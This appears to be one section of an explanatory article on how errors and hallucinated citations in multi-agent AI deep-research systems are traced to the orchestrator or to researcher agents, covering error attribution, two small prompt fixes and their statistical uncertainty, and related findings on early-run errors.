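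MS-Agent had a similar pattern. None of the orchestrator's mistakes were hallucinations, compared with 78% of the reporter's and 92% of the researchers'. This is partly due to how the test assigns citations. MS-Agent's research notes list their sources separately instead of citing them after each sentence, so Hirsch and colleagues credit every sentence with every source in its note. The test can therefore find few citation errors, and most of the mistakes it can find are hallucinations. AI-Q's researchers cite sources within the text, so its figures don't have this problem.

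### From the final report back to the error

Many of an agent's mistakes never reach the reader, because the orchestrator uses only part of what it receives. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also measured citation recall in the final reports, checking them against the source pages. They took the pages from each system's log instead of fetching them again, and ignored any cited address that wasn't in the log. Recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

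For each sentence that failed, they ran the five-step test on the agent that wrote it. If the test found an error, they assigned it to that agent. If the sentence passed, they followed the supporting spans identified by the test back to the agents that wrote them and tested the sentences there. The search ended at an error or at an original web page.

One of AI-Q's reports stated that the US Space Force planned to integrate data on objects between the Earth and the Moon into shared databases. The orchestrator had correctly summarised a researcher's note, and the researcher had accurately repeated a summary from the search tool. But none of the pages behind that summary mentioned shared databases, so the report linked to real articles that didn't support the claim.

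Most traces ended sooner:

| System | Errors from the orchestrator | Errors from other agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 84.7% | Researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | 52.6% | Reporter 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | 100% | None |

In AI-Q, about 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors, and nearly half were sentences with no citation. In one case, a researcher's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter for the company's plan to keep most of its major holdings. The orchestrator paraphrased the note but dropped the link. A reader might doubt the sentence, but the evidence was available, so the system could have restored the citation.

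About 99% of the errors from MS-Agent's orchestrator were citation errors. MS-Agent stores evidence in notes with identifiers, which its agents cite while they work. The orchestrator is supposed to replace each identifier with the web addresses stored in the note, but some final reports still contained markers such as [Note: 02e74b]. Hirsch and colleagues discarded these markers because readers can't open the notes. A sentence could therefore fail even if the note supported it.

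An ordinary program could fix this by looking up each identifier and inserting its address. MS-Agent's low recall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its reports contain more invented claims than AI-Q's. Hallucinations made up about 11% of the errors in MS-Agent's final reports, compared with about 31% in AI-Q's.

TrajectoryKit had a more serious problem, because 95% of its errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to pages that didn't contain them. It still scored competitively with MS-Agent on RACE, Du and colleagues' separate measure of report quality.

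### Two small repairs to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator source snippets in place of the researcher agents' notes. AI-Q already attached the snippets to the end of each note, so the change only required deleting the text above them. The researcher agents still chose which pages to cite, but the orchestrator no longer read their summaries.

The other change was to add one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

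They tested each change separately on 50 English tasks. RACE, the quality measure, divides a report's score by the sum of its own score and that of a reference report, so 50 means that the two are equally good. The results, with standard errors, were:

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Quality (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets in place of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
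| Added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The original version's recall is higher here than the 58.7% above because that figure covers only 20 tasks.

The improvement in recall, which Hirsch and colleagues call substantial, is about as large as its uncertainty. If we treat the runs as independent, the 5.2-point gain from snippets has a standard error of √(3.9² + 4.1²), or about 5.7 points, and the 5.1-point gain from the instruction has a standard error of about 5.0 points. Either gain could be due to chance. All versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question might give a more precise result, but the published averages don't allow that.

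The evidence is somewhat better for the gain in precision with snippets, which was 6.5 points with a standard error of about 3.6. Neither change had a detectable effect on quality. Both take little enough effort to be worth trying, but a builder should measure the effect on more tasks before relying on it.

The added instruction also changed the kinds of errors the orchestrator made. Sentences without a citation fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but citation errors overall fell only from 70% to 60%. So the other two kinds of citation error, reliance on uncited input and insufficient citations, must have risen from about 22% to 47%. Perhaps the orchestrator added citations that didn't cover everything in the sentence.

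### Does the last writer get too much of the blame?

The trace starts with the last writer and stops at the first error, so it is biased towards blaming the orchestrator. Suppose an orchestrator and a researcher each independently introduce an error into 30% of sentences, and every error makes the final sentence fail. The trace assigns 30% of sentences to the orchestrator. It reaches the researcher only in the other 70%, and 30% of those contain a researcher error, which is 21% of all sentences. The orchestrator gets 59% of the blame (30 / 51), even though both agents are equally unreliable.

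This doesn't fully explain the result for AI-Q, where the researchers had the higher error rate. Under the same assumptions, if the orchestrator picked sentences from their notes at random, its share of the errors would be:

0.309 / (0.309 + 0.691 × 0.708) ≈ 39%

The actual share was 84.7%, so most of the researchers' mistakes must have dropped out for other reasons. The orchestrator may have chosen the better sentences or relied on the attached snippets. A researcher's sentence can also be unsupported by the text the researcher received but supported by the full web page. If the orchestrator repeats that sentence with a link to the page, the sentence passes the recall check, so no trace begins.

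Continuing the trace after the first error would show how many other errors it hides. A hallucination can't be traced further because no spans fully support the sentence. But the other three error types do have such spans, and they account for about 140 of the 200 errors that Hirsch and colleagues assigned to AI-Q's orchestrator. The researcher's sentence behind each of these could also be tested, and some would probably contain a second error.

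After the added instruction, the orchestrator's share of AI-Q's errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and the researchers' share rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. The researchers' share would rise even if they made the same number of errors, because the orchestrator made fewer. But removing an orchestrator's error can also reveal a researcher's error that it had hidden, so a builder who fixes the last step will probably find more errors in earlier steps.

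The judge's own mistakes have a similar effect. If it wrongly rejects the orchestrator's sentence, the trace ends there and the orchestrator gets the blame. To blame a researcher correctly, the judge has to be right about both agents. If each test is 76% accurate and the errors are independent, it would be right both times in only about 58% of cases.

It's also hard to separate the effect of an agent's role from the effect of the model it runs on. AI-Q's orchestrator runs on GPT-5.2 and its researcher agents on the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B, so the researcher agents' higher error rate may come from the weaker model. Hirsch and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the difference in hallucinations, but acknowledge that they didn't test it by running the same model in every role.

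TrajectoryKit runs one model, gpt-oss-20b, in every role, so differences between models can't explain differences between roles. Its orchestrator made mistakes in 92.5% of sentences and its researcher agents in 50.0%. This suggests that assembling a report is harder for this model than writing notes, although the two jobs also differ in the length and number of their inputs.

MS-Agent's reporter and researchers also share a model, GPT-5 mini. The reporter had a higher error rate (61.6% compared with 46.6%). Hallucinations affected about 48% of the reporter's sentences and 43% of the researchers', so most of the gap comes from citation errors, which the test rarely detects in MS-Agent's research notes. GPT-5 mini was also the judge, so it graded its own output for both the reporter and the researchers.

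### Errors that begin early in a run

Looking for the earliest error can give a different result. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, reconstructed the visible steps of six research systems and split them into planned actions and individual claims. When a cited page didn't support a claim, they searched everything else the system had retrieved. They counted the claim as misattributed if another page supported it and as fabricated if none did.

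Depending on the system, 9.8% to 15.1% of claims were fabricated and 7.5% to 21.4% were misattributed. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the researchers chose 75 of their 100 questions for having produced many hallucinations in two other systems and designed the other 25 to have no answer. Distinguishing the two kinds of error is still useful to a builder, because a system can fix a misattributed claim just by changing the citation.

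Zhan and colleagues then linked each error to later ones that depended on it. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. In Salesforce's open-source system, more than 40% of errors came in the last third.

The result for Gemini and OpenAI is compatible with the finding that most errors in AI-Q's reports came from the orchestrator, because the systems are different and Zhan and colleagues divided runs by time instead of by agent. An early error also has more later steps to affect, so errors that lead to others will tend to occur early.

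Some of these errors affect what the system does next. In the five systems whose plans were visible, no more than 1.8% of planned actions relied on an earlier hallucination, but a citation check on the final report could miss the effects of those actions. Suppose an early agent in the trial example misread "31 withdrew" as "31% withdrew". The orchestrator might then send other agents to find out why so many patients leave drug trials. Their findings could be accurate and correctly cited, but most of the report could be about a problem that this trial didn't have.
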